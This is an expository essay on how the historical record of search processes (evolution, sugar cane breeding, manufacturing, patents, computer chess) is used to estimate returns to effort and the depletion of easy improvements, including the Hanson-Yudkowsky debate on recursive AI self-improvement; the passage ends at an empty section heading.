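# Estimating returns to effort and the supply of easy improvements from the historical record

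## What is being estimated, and why anyone wants it

A search process is anything that tries variations on a design and keeps the better ones. Natural selection does this with organisms, a firm's engineers with products, and a scientific field with theories and methods. Each uses inputs such as mutations, working hours or computing power to produce improvements. Biologists and economists have long records of such searches. Since the late 1990s, people who forecast the course of artificial intelligence have used those records to estimate how much improvement a given amount of effort has produced and how much easy improvement is left.

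A workshop that builds small diesel engines for pumps might want them to burn less fuel. A mechanic changes one thing, such as the shape of an injector nozzle, runs the engine on a test bench, and keeps the new part if fuel consumption drops. The owner records the hours worked and the fuel saved. Plotting total fuel saved against total hours worked gives the workshop's returns curve, which is the relation between the cumulative effort put into a search and the cumulative improvement it yields.

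The logbook covers only past work, and the savings from the next few hundred hours depend on the changes the mechanics could still make to the current engine. Suppose there are 200 of these, each takes five hours to build and test, and ten of them would each save two units of fuel. A shop that tried them all in random order would spend 1,000 hours and save 20 units, or 0.02 units an hour. That rate depends on the density of easy improvements, which is the share of changes within reach of the current design that would improve it, weighted by how much each improves it and how little effort it takes to find. Most people call this low-hanging fruit. It sets the slope of the returns curve at the point the search has reached.

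The density is a fact about the present, but people confuse it with the curve, which records the past, because the last stretch of a curve is usually the best available guide to the slope at its tip. That guide can be wrong in either direction. The shop may have tried its last good idea on Friday, in which case the logbook shows steady improvement even though no improvements are left to find. Or a supplier may have just begun to sell a better alloy, so that fifty changes that were useless last month are now worth trying. The most common problem is depletion, the fall in density that occurs because sensible mechanics try the easiest changes first.

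### Four shapes

Most arguments about returns are about which of four curves relates output to effort. The quickest way to tell the curves apart is to compare what happens to cumulative output when cumulative effort doubles. In the table, *E* is cumulative effort and *Y* is cumulative output. The numbers are invented, and all start from an output of 10 after 1,000 hours.

| Shape | Formula | When effort doubles, output | Output at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hours |
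|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | *Y* = *a* log *E* + *c* | rises by a fixed amount | 10, 12, 14 |
| Power law (exponent ½) | *Y* = *aE*^½ | rises by a fixed factor, here 1.41 | 10, 14.1, 20 |
| Linear | *Y* = *aE* | doubles | 10, 20, 40 |
| Exponential | *Y* = *e*^(*cE*) | squares | 10, 100, 10,000 |

On the logarithmic curve the slope halves each time effort doubles. This is the curve people have in mind when they complain that a field needs exponentially more work for each equal step forward. A power law is gentler: with an exponent of ½ the slope falls only to 71 percent of its former value at each doubling. The exponent can take other values, and at exactly 1 the power law becomes the straight line, where the ten-thousandth hour buys as much as the tenth. On the exponential curve every hour multiplies output by the same factor, so the opportunities get richer as the search proceeds.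 (The squaring holds if output counts as a multiple of its starting level.)

### Effort and the calendar

Cumulative effort is the total effort spent to date. Effort per year is how fast the search moves along the horizontal axis. Adding a second mechanic doubles that speed and, if the two mechanics don't interfere with each other, doesn't change the curve.

Within a single search, returns to effort at any one moment can look quite different from returns to effort summed over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an example in a 2008 blog post, now a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Suppose the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large. The best of *N* draws then grows roughly as log *N*, so Yudkowsky expected the speed of evolution at any moment to rise only as the logarithm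 of population size, until the population was already trying every nearby mutation. But if the population stays constant, and each improved design has neighbours as promising as the last one had, the improvements add up over generations, and returns are linear in cumulative effort. He admitted that he was eyeballing this and had not done the mathematics, but the distinction does not depend on his having the biology right.

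Calendar time causes more trouble, because historical records nearly always include dates but rarely include effort. Under Moore's law, in the form that matters here, the cost of computing falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, shows that Wright's law turns into Moore's law whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. While that growth lasts, the dates alone cannot separate a technology that improves by itself from one that improves because an industry keeps putting more effort into it. Hoffman also cites a study of many industries by Nagy and colleagues, in which production took less time to double than costs took to halve, so effort was growing faster than the technology improved, even though the improvement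 looked like a smooth exponential when plotted by date.

Plotting gains against time can also hide depletion completely. If a field has logarithmic returns and doubles its cumulative effort every year, it will make the same gain every year. A plot of its gains against time will be a straight line, which doesn't show that each gain took twice as much effort as the last. Yudkowsky made the general point in June 2008, when he complained that forecasters were drawing the wrong graph. He wrote that the right one was "optimization power in versus optimized product out, not optimized product versus time."

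### How the question reached AI forecasting

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had been speaking since the 1980s of a coming "singularity", a point at which machines smarter than people would take over invention and change would become too fast to follow. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

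Hanson had argued that progress in AI must rest on a great many small insights. If half a dozen great insights accounted for most of it, he reasoned, they would fit on one page, and anyone who had read the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which he thought plainly false. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, countered with evidence from the biologist Orr, who had challenged the view that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations and found that the sizes of adaptive mutations fit an exponential distribution.

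This question arose in an exchange a few days after the official close. Yudkowsky had claimed that when a system's rate of improvement depends on its own level, improvement either peters out or feeds on itself and rises sharply. Hanson (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, replied that economists had already studied such equations extensively, and that letting a formerly fixed factor grow does not make growth explode.

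The next day Hanson described the mechanism. He imagined a program with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As the program improves, it can evaluate and carry out any given idea more quickly. But it starts with the ideas that are easiest and most likely to work, so over time it has more failures for each success, and each success takes more work. Hanson asked why the program's ability should grow faster than the difficulty of its problems, when computer hardware had not behaved that way.

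Suppose each success makes a program 10 percent faster at everything. If each success also takes 10 percent more work than the last, successes arrive at a steady rate. If it takes 5 percent more, they come faster and faster. If it takes 20 percent more, each wait is about 9 percent longer than the one before, and by the twentieth success the wait is nearly six times as long as at the start. The program's design can be the same in all three cases, which differ only in how quickly the easy improvements run out.

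Yudkowsky (1998) welcomed this kind of argument and conceded a good part of it. He agreed that for a program at a fixed level of intelligence, improvements would come easily at first and get harder later, but he was concerned with what happens as the program moves from one level to the next. He compared the program to someone climbing a ladder whose arms grow a little at each rung. If the added reach is enough for the next rung, the climber goes on to the top; otherwise, the climber hangs there until a human gives a push. Hanson replied that the same logic applies to the rungs, because programmers also try their best ideas for fundamental changes of architecture first.

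Yudkowsky then argued that each jump in intelligence lets the program write a new list. By 28 September Hanson had granted that a growing mind can add to its list and re-rank its items. He said that other familiar processes by which intelligence grows can do the same, but in practice they have rarely produced growth faster than exponential.

This argument is better than its setting might suggest. Both men accepted that a given list of improvements gets used up, but they disagreed about whether the searcher's own progress adds new ones fast enough to matter, which one could in principle measure.

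### Slope, efficiency and recalcitrance

The two met again in 2008 in a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, much of it about whether history can settle such a question. The debate's lasting contribution here is a set of terms from Yudkowsky's post of 21 November, which divided the speed of a search at any moment into three parts. "Optimization resources" are what the search can use, such as computing power or the number of individuals in a population. "Optimization efficiency" is a curve showing how much search power a given quantity of resources generates, and it depends on how the searcher is built. The "optimization slope" is, as a later post defined it, "the goodness and number of opportunities" in the region being explored.

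He applied the terms to the history of life. Cells mostly raised the slope, since they opened up a rich new region of designs built on specialization and division of labour. Sex improved efficiency by changing the cycle of mutation and selection. Farming added resources by putting a hundred times as many brains to work, whatever it did for the quality of each one. All three kinds of change could speed up improvement, and we could not tell them apart from a record of speed alone.

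These boundaries are not always clear. Yudkowsky noticed, in discussing DNA, that a change which drastically reorganizes the region of possible designs is hard to distinguish from a change in the searcher. The same difficulty arises in the engine shop. A mechanic experienced enough to rule out half of the 190 useless changes without building them would save the same 20 units of fuel in 525 hours instead of 1,000. The slope of the returns curve would nearly double, even though the engine offered the same opportunities as before. The density of easy improvements therefore depends on who is searching, because it takes account of the effort needed to find them.

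In the most widely used formulation, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* describes optimization power as the effort applied to the problem, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. Hoffman restates recalcitrance as the work needed for one more unit of intelligence, which is the reciprocal of the slope of the returns curve. If an hour in the workshop saves 0.02 units of fuel, the engine's recalcitrance is 50 hours per unit of fuel saved.

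### When the improvements go back into the search

For most searches, the slope matters only to whoever funds them. A more economical diesel pump, for example, does not make the mechanics better at designing pumps. AI forecasters are interested in the case of reinvestment, where the improvements a search finds increase the effort or skill that goes into the search itself.

Yudkowsky's illustration is a bond that pays ten dollars a year. Spend the interest and your takings grow along a straight line. Put it into more bonds and they grow exponentially, though no bond has become any more generous. Hoffman works out what this does to Bostrom's equation. Let *I* be the system's intelligence and *R* its recalcitrance, and suppose that the system eventually does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that its intelligence can stand in for the effort. Leaving out a constant, the equation becomes

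d*I*/d*t* = *I* / *R*(*I*).

If *R* is constant, the returns curve is a straight line, and intelligence grows exponentially over time. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the returns curve is a power law with exponent ½, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If *R* falls as 1/*I*, the returns curve is exponential, and the solution goes to infinity at a finite date. If *R* grows exponentially with *I*, the returns curve is logarithmic, and reinvestment achieves hardly anything.

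Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls that last case an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself and gains log(*w*). If it adds that gain to its next attempt, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. The first round of reinvestment adds a tenth of a percent, and later rounds add almost nothing. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, has a similar limit. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that it can rewrite itself once and gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, but cannot improve itself again.

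In the fizzle, one of three outcomes he sketches, millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and life goes on much as before. In the middle case, AI raises the growth rate of the whole economy gradually enough to give people some chance to react. In the third, a single system reinvests its gains so quickly that it far exceeds human ability before anyone can build a new chip factory. These outcomes call for very different preparations, and in his account, which one occurs depends on the size of the returns on reinvested thought.

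Using intelligence in place of effort is a large assumption, since a system that scores twice as high on some measure of ability need not do twice as much useful research. The shape of a growth curve also doesn't determine its timing. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that even if one accepts an equation whose solution goes to infinity, substantial growth could still take centuries, depending on the equation's constants.

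## How the supply of improvements determines the shape of the curve

The outcomes that Yudkowsky sketched follow from different returns curves, which so far have been assumptions. Biologists and economists derive such curves from models of where improvements come from. Some models treat the supply of improvements as a fixed stock that the searcher samples at random. Others allow only small changes to a working design, or let each discovery add to the supply.

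### Blind draws

Suppose the mechanics in the engine shop don't know what makes a good injector nozzle. They make nozzles at random, test each one, and keep the best so far. Each nozzle is a draw from the same distribution, and testing one doesn't help them predict how good the next will be.

After *n* draws, the chance that the next one is a new best is 1/(*n* + 1). *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review of the subject, calls the proof the stick-shuffling argument. If you shuffle *n* + 1 sticks of different lengths and lay them in a row, each is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the longest comes last is 1/(*n* + 1). This doesn't depend on the lengths, so the result holds for any distribution without ties, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) points out.

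The 101st nozzle thus has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best yet, and the 10,001st has a 1 in 10,001 chance. The expected number of new bests is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which comes to 5.2 for the first 100 tests and 9.8 for the first 10,000. The last 9,900 tests are therefore expected to produce fewer new bests than the first 100. The density of easy improvements falls here, even though nobody chose the easy changes first, because each new best is harder to beat than the one before.

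Luck has a large effect on how many improvements a search finds. According to *Records in a changing world*, the number of new bests after *n* draws in a long search follows a Poisson distribution with a mean close to the natural logarithm of *n*. After 10,000 draws the standard deviation is about three, so if two teams ran the same search, one could easily find seven new bests and the other thirteen.

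The figure 1/(*n* + 1) is also an average over all such searches, and a shop that finds an excellent nozzle early will wait longer for a better one than this average implies. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, calculates how much the true chance that the next test beats the current best varies between searches. In a long search, that chance multiplied by the number of tests so far follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one, whatever distribution the results come from. After 100 tests, the chance lies between about 1 in 1,950 and 1 in 33 in nine searches out of ten, so someone who knows only how many tests a shop has run can place it only within a roughly sixtyfold range.

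### The tail sets the size of the gains

How much each new best adds depends on the upper tail of the distribution, the part beyond the best draw so far. The table gives the expected best draw as a multiple of the average draw.

| Distribution of quality | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a ceiling at twice the average | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 1 percent |
| Exponential | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.9 times |
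| Pareto, index 2 | 8.9 | 89 | 10 times |

If design quality follows a Pareto distribution of index 2, the chance of exceeding a given high quality falls to a quarter each time that quality doubles. This decline is slow enough that very good designs are rare but not practically impossible. In an exponential distribution, they become rare much faster as quality increases.

The gains differ because the distribution determines how far each new best exceeds the previous one. With an exponential tail, the average margin equals the average draw, however high the previous best was. This is why 5.2 and 9.8 appear both as the number of new bests and as the size of the best. With a Pareto tail, the average margin is a fixed percentage of the previous best. With the uniform distribution, a new best closes, on average, half of the remaining gap to the ceiling.

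Jones gives the growth of the best draw with the number of draws, *K*, for many other tails. The best draw grows as *K*^(1/*β*) for a Pareto tail of index *β*, as log *K* for an exponential tail, and as the square root of log *K* for a normal distribution. These results match the four shapes of returns curve. An exponential tail yields the logarithmic curve and a Pareto tail yields the power law. The straight line requires a Pareto tail of index 1, which is so heavy that the average draw is infinite. The exponential curve requires a still heavier tail, in which even the logarithm of quality has a Pareto tail of index 1. Jones includes that case to illustrate his method and does not think it realistic.

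Blind search in a fixed pool therefore has diminishing returns unless the tail is extremely heavy. Anyone who expects linear returns needs either a reason to think the tail is that heavy or a different explanation of where improvements come from.

### Sugar cane, factories and patents

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, built their model of blind draws after studying sugar cane breeding. In each period, a research team tests *n* varieties and adopts the best if it beats the variety in use. If yields are exponentially distributed, the expected best of *n* trials is *θ* + (1/*λ*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), where *θ* is the lowest yield the team can draw and 1/*λ* is the average amount by which yields exceed *θ*.

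The breeding station in Barbados began crossing sugar canes at random in 1880. Random crossing produced ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, only one between 1914 and 1928, and one more by 1939, along with three minor ones. In 1929 the station also began crossing canes for particular traits, and this programme produced 14 commercially important varieties in ten years. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. Over the same decade, random crossing took 13,000 seedlings per success.

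Evenson and Kislev take this as evidence that returns diminish within one population and recover in a new one. Returns did fall, as the model of blind draws predicts, but by much less. At those rates, the first five varieties took 9,000 seedlings and the next nine took about 24,000 more. If each variety had been a new best in a series of blind draws, the second batch of seedlings should have yielded one or two successes instead of nine. A variety could probably succeed commercially without being the best overall, for example because it suited a particular soil. Counts of successes test the model only if each success had to beat everything before it.

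In Evenson and Kislev's model, a team stops testing once the expected gain from one more trial, valued over all future harvests, falls below the cost of the trial. They call a technology at this point "exhausted", and they stress that this is an economic condition. Better varieties may still exist, and the search will resume if the cost of testing falls.

Muth applied random search to production costs. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains the simplest case of his model. A factory draws new methods at random, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and keeps the cheapest. After *t* draws, the expected cost is 1/(1 + *t*). Each success halves the cost on average, but halving the cost also halves the chance that the next draw will beat it. Together, these effects make cost a power law in the number of attempts, as in Wright's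 law if attempts rise in proportion to production.

This is the uniform distribution from the table, with the saving and the remaining cost adding up to the original cost. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the saving rises only from 0.990 to 0.9999 of the original cost, while the remaining cost falls a hundredfold. An analyst who plotted the savings could conclude that the search was finished, even though a plot of the same factory's costs would show no slowing.

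*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) extends the argument to a whole economy. In the model, an idea is patentable if it beats all earlier ideas for making the same good, so the tenth idea for a good earns a patent with probability 1/10. Total patents then grow as the logarithm of total research. If research grows by a constant percentage a year, the number of new patents each year stays constant. Kortum thought this explained why patents by American inventors had barely increased since the 1950s, even though American companies employed many more scientists and engineers.

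Productivity had nevertheless kept growing at a fairly constant rate. A constant number of patents a year can produce that growth only if the average patent is a constant percentage improvement, and Kortum proves that only a Pareto distribution has this property. In the published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), productivity growth is therefore proportional to the growth of the research stock.

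Kortum chose the distribution to fit the growth record, so the record isn't independent evidence that ideas have a Pareto tail. Jones also objects that economists usually try to explain Pareto distributions instead of assuming them. Even with a Pareto tail, the returns to research can be small. Kortum reported that econometric estimates of the exponent linking productivity to the research stock were generally below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by about 7 percent.

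### Searching near a working design

Natural selection and mechanics both make small changes to designs that already work. Their chances of finding an improvement depend on how many of the nearby designs are better. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a geometric model of this process. An organism has *n* traits, and each trait is one dimension of a space. One point in that space, the optimum, is the best possible combination of traits, and the organism is at a distance *d* from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

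Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give Fisher's result for large *n*. The chance that a mutation helps is

*P* = ½ erfc(*x*/√2), where *x* = *r*√*n* / (2*d*).

Here erfc is the complementary error function, and the right-hand side is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. A tiny step has nearly an even chance of helping, since about half of all directions lead closer to the optimum. A larger step is less likely to help, because in a space of many dimensions most random directions are almost at right angles to the direction of the optimum, and a long sideways step ends further from the optimum than it began.

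In an organism with 100 traits, 31 percent of mutations of size 1 are helpful at a distance of 10 from the optimum. The share falls to 16 percent at a distance of 5 and 2.3 percent at 2.5, so the first halving of the distance cuts the supply of helpful mutations by half, and the second cuts it to a seventh. The share also falls as the number of traits rises. At a distance of 10, it is 40 percent for an organism with 25 traits and 16 percent for one with 400.

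A search near its optimum can still improve by taking smaller steps, but each step is worth less. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must come from small mutations. Hwang and colleagues recount how Motoo Kimura and later H. Allen Orr qualified this. A mutation with a very small benefit usually disappears by chance before it spreads, so medium-sized mutations contribute most. The engine shop has the same problem with savings too small for its test bench to detect.

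Orr studied this model and found that step sizes follow an exponential distribution, a result Yudkowsky cited in his mailing-list exchange with Hanson. The result supports the claim that a few large steps produce much of the improvement. But the average step also shrinks as the population approaches the optimum, so the result doesn't support the idea that large steps will keep coming. Biologists still use the model to interpret measured mutation effects, as in *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*.

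### Rugged landscapes

A search can get stuck in Fisher's space even though the space has a single smooth peak. Hwang and colleagues suppose that only a certain set of mutations is available and that their effects on the traits add up. Far from the optimum, whether a mutation helps depends little on the others, but close to it, two mutations that each help alone may overshoot when combined. A search gets stuck at combinations that no single further change can improve, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of mutations available.

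*Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) studies walks in which a searcher keeps moving from one design to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. The extreme case is an uncorrelated landscape, where a design's quality gives no information about the quality of its neighbours. Suppose the current design is better than half of all designs. Half of its neighbours are then better than it is, and the searcher moves to one of these at random. On average, the new design falls in the middle of the better half, so a quarter of its own neighbours are better. After the next move the fraction is an eighth, and it keeps halving with each further move.

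If each design has 1,000 neighbours, ten halvings bring the expected number of better neighbours below one. Kauffman and Levin therefore estimated the length of such a walk as about the base-2 logarithm of the number of neighbours. Their argument was heuristic. Each step halves the fraction of better neighbours on average, but a lucky move can eliminate most of those that remain. Averaging the logarithm of the fraction instead gives a walk of about seven steps.

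Each improvement halves the fraction of neighbours that are better, so finding the next one takes about twice as much effort. If half of the neighbours are better at first, a searcher testing them at random needs about two tests to find one, then four, then eight. The number of successes therefore grows with the logarithm of total effort, as it does with blind draws and for the same reason. Unlike blind drawing, this search ends at a local peak, where no single change leads to the far better designs that may exist elsewhere.

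On the uncorrelated landscape, a design's quality has no bearing on the quality of its neighbours. Yudkowsky's example of linear returns needs nearly the opposite assumption, for instance that each neighbour's quality equals the present quality plus a random amount from a fixed distribution. Most real designs presumably fall between these two cases, because a slightly altered good engine is usually still fairly good. How fast returns diminish then depends on how much of a design's quality survives a change.

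### Parts that must change together

In most machines, a change in one part forces changes in others. McNerney and colleagues model a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. At each attempt, the searcher picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and for every component that depends on it. The new version replaces the old only if the combined cost of these components falls.

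Larger clusters of components are much harder to improve. Suppose each component's new cost is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the whole cluster currently costs 0.1. For a cluster of one component, each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of lowering the cost. The chance falls to 1 in 200 for two components that must change together, and to 1 in 6,000 for three. In general, the chance is *C*^*d*/*d*!, where *C* is the cluster's current cost and *d* is the number of components in it.

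McNerney and colleagues derive a power law from this. After many attempts, cost falls as *t*^(−1/(*γd*)), where *t* is the number of attempts. *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 when costs are spread evenly. If *γd* is 1, doubling the attempts halves the cost. If *γd* is 3, each doubling cuts the cost to about 80 percent of its previous level, a figure often seen in industry, and halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. Having more components lengthens the slow stretch at the start but does not change the exponent.

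When clusters differ in size, bottlenecks appear. A component can become cheaper through a redesign of its own cluster or of any other cluster that includes it. Its progress depends on the smallest of these clusters, since redesigns of that cluster succeed most often. The whole technology eventually improves only as fast as its slowest-improving component. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that component's smallest cluster the design complexity, and it replaces *d* in the formula.

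Bottlenecks also affect how smooth the record looks. In simulations of designs with seven components, costs fell steadily when four components were tied for slowest to improve, because their jumps averaged out. When one component improved far more slowly than the rest, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. A sudden drop in a historical record may therefore reflect a single bottleneck rather than a brilliant idea or a surge of effort.

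McNerney and colleagues proposed checking their theory against engineers' charts of which parts depend on which. They saw this as difficult because nobody has an independent measure of *γ*, and historical sources record units produced or money spent instead of attempts. The model also leaves out skill, since its searcher changes parts at random and learns nothing from earlier attempts. A good engineer does better, and may also redesign the machine so that fewer parts depend on each other, which in the model makes the returns curve steeper from then on.

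### When one discovery opens others

In all the models that lead to a limit or diminishing returns, the searcher works through a fixed supply of possibilities. Replenishment is the opposite effect, in which new possibilities enter the supply, often because of what the search has already found.

*Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on Kortum's theory, shows how much the supply of improvements affects growth. Suppose discoveries have a Pareto distribution of index 3, and the technology in use is twice as productive as the worst possible discovery. One discovery in eight is then an improvement. If the distribution stays fixed while the technology in use doubles in productivity, the share falls to one in 64, and after another doubling to one in 512. With a constant number of researchers, growth slows toward zero. Suppose instead that the whole distribution moves up in proportion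 to the technology in use, because researchers who know the latest design no longer waste time on obsolete ones. One discovery in eight is then an improvement at every stage, and each improvement raises productivity by 50 percent on average. Growth continues indefinitely, and the returns curve is exponential.

The note assumes this movement but does not explain it. One explanation, from Evenson and Kislev, is that basic research raises the distribution from which applied research draws. If basic research raises it by the same amount each year, technology in use eventually improves by that amount each year too. When testing falls behind, the gap between knowledge and practice widens, the next tests succeed more often, and practice catches up. Doubling the number of tests narrows the gap but does not speed up improvement in the long run. A historian who compared two long periods with different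 amounts of testing could therefore find the same rate of progress in both and wrongly conclude that testing was useless, even though progress would stop without it.

Discoveries can also become parts of later discoveries. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a computer model by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolve towards a set of goals. Complex circuits appeared only after there were circuits of intermediate complexity to build on. A record of such a search could show no progress on a hard goal for a long time and then rapid success, even if effort stayed constant.

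Jones formalizes this by treating new ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients, so *N* ingredients make 2^*N* possible recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make about a million. Even if recipe quality has an exponential tail, going from ten to twenty ingredients nearly doubles the expected quality of the best recipe, from 7.5 to 14.4 times the average. The best recipe therefore improves almost in proportion to the number of ingredients, and steady growth no longer requires a Pareto tail.

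This result depends on how one counts effort. In Jones's model, researchers who evaluate a new ingredient learn the value of every recipe it makes possible. The eleventh ingredient adds 1,024 recipes and the twenty-first adds about a million. If each recipe needed its own test, returns to testing would be logarithmic again. Combining ingredients greatly enlarges the supply of improvements, but it makes them easy to find only if researchers can rule out most combinations without testing them.

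The two theories make different predictions about the number of discoveries. A constant number per year is enough for steady growth with a Pareto tail, because each new best is a large improvement, but the number must keep rising with a thin tail, because each improvement is small. Jones argues that patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours combination. Kortum found a flat trend in American patents, but he left out those by foreign inventors and acknowledged that including them would show a clear rise.

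In biology, a changing environment can replenish the supply of improvements by moving the optimum. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that organisms with more traits can adapt in larger steps when the optimum moves, although they adapt in smaller steps when it is fixed. But a population following a moving optimum may only be keeping pace with its surroundings, in which case counting its successful mutations as cumulative improvement would overestimate how much it had improved.

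### Why a smooth curve can hide a limit

A search reveals only the part of the distribution it has already reached. Suppose, in the example of nozzles with an exponential tail, that the laws of physics ruled out any nozzle better than 12 times the average. Without that limit, 10,000 draws would have only a 6 percent chance of including a nozzle above 12. Nearly all searches of that length would therefore look the same with or without the limit, and the expected best would be about 9.8 in either case. After a million draws, the expected best would be 14.4 without the limit, but no search could exceed 12 with it.

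The number of successes doesn't indicate how much improvement remains, because new bests arrive at the same rate whatever the distribution. The sizes of the new bests are informative, but a search of 10,000 draws produces only about ten of them. A complete log of attempts would help, because near misses also show how quickly results become rarer as quality rises. Historical records usually omit the failures, so there is little data for estimating what remains.

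Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* derives both the power-law fall in cost and its eventual end from random search in a fixed population of possibilities. Costs can therefore fit a power law well even if they may later stop falling. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. After ten draws, the expected lowest cost is 0.10 with this floor and 0.09 without it, a difference easily hidden by chance variation. After 1,000 draws, it is 0.011 with the floor and 0.001 without it.

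Progress can also slow without any floor, when a bottleneck that was once a small part of the cost becomes most of it. If 90 percent of a machine's cost falls in inverse proportion to attempts, and the other 10 percent falls only in inverse proportion to their fourth root, the first tenfold increase in attempts cuts the total cost to about a seventh. The second cuts it to between a third and a quarter of its new level, and each one after that roughly halves it. A forecaster who fitted a line to the early costs would miss this slowdown, though an engineer could foresee it from the machine's design.

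### What each model implies for a record

In the table, "per doubling" means each time cumulative effort doubles, with effort counted in attempts.

| Supply of improvements | New successes | Cumulative output | Other signs in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind draws, quality has a ceiling | About 0.7 per doubling | Levels off | Each success closes about half of the remaining gap |
| Blind draws, exponential tail | About 0.7 per doubling | Logarithmic | Successes add equal amounts on average |
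| Blind draws, Pareto tail | About 0.7 per doubling | Power law | Successes add equal percentages on average |
| Blind draws of cost, evenly spread down to zero | About 0.7 per doubling | Cost falls as 1/attempts | Cost flattens if the true floor is above zero |
| Small changes near one fixed optimum | Frequent at first, then rare if step size stays fixed | Rises, then levels off | Later successes tend to be smaller |
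| Uncorrelated rugged landscape | About 0.7 per doubling, then none | Stops at a local peak | Progress resumes only after a jump to a distant design |
| Parts that must change together | Rarer as clusters grow | Cost falls as a power law with exponent 1/(*γd*) | Smooth with many equal bottlenecks, stepped with one |
| Distribution rises in proportion to the current best | Constant share of attempts | Exponential | No fall in the success rate |
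| New fields open from time to time | Success rate jumps, then declines | A series of flattening arcs | Old fields stall while new ones advance, as in Barbados |

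## Choosing what counts as output, effort and a fair sample

To match a record to one of these models, an analyst has to choose a unit for output, a unit for effort and a set of records to examine. Each choice can change the shape of the curve. Computer chess is a good example because programmers have measured both its output and effort for decades.

### The same games in different units

Elo ratings predict how chess players will score against each other. Under the formula in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should be ten times more likely to win. In general, a lead of *D* points gives odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1.

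Suppose that each doubling of a program's computing power adds 60 points. This figure is illustrative, but it is close to a planning estimate quoted in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling. Sixty points multiply the odds by 10^0.15, or about 1.41, which is almost exactly the square root of 2. The odds therefore grow roughly as the square root of computing power.

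| Computing power | Elo lead over the original program | Odds of beating it | Share of games won, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67 percent |
| 16 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80 percent |
| 1,024 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97 percent |
| 1,048,576 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9 percent |

Plotted against computing power, the same games give a logarithmic curve in Elo, a power law in the odds of winning, and a curve that levels off in the share of games won. If each doubling of computing power added 120 Elo points instead of 60, returns would still be logarithmic in Elo, but the odds would rise in direct proportion to computing power.

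The choice of output measure affects how to read the main result of Thompson and colleagues. They studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and concluded that linear improvement takes exponentially more computing power. They contrasted this with the power law that economists usually assume. In their sample of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. If Elo differences are converted to odds, this relationship is a power law with an exponent of 0.6.

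Their weather figures have a similar problem. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a cut of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, so the same cut grew from 6 percent of the error to 11 percent. The linear trend can't continue for long, since about nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

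The logarithmic finding holds in the units Thompson and colleagues chose. They also argue that further progress is becoming uneconomic, but whether it is depends on how much a rating point or a degree is worth to people.

### Chess ratings in 2013 and now

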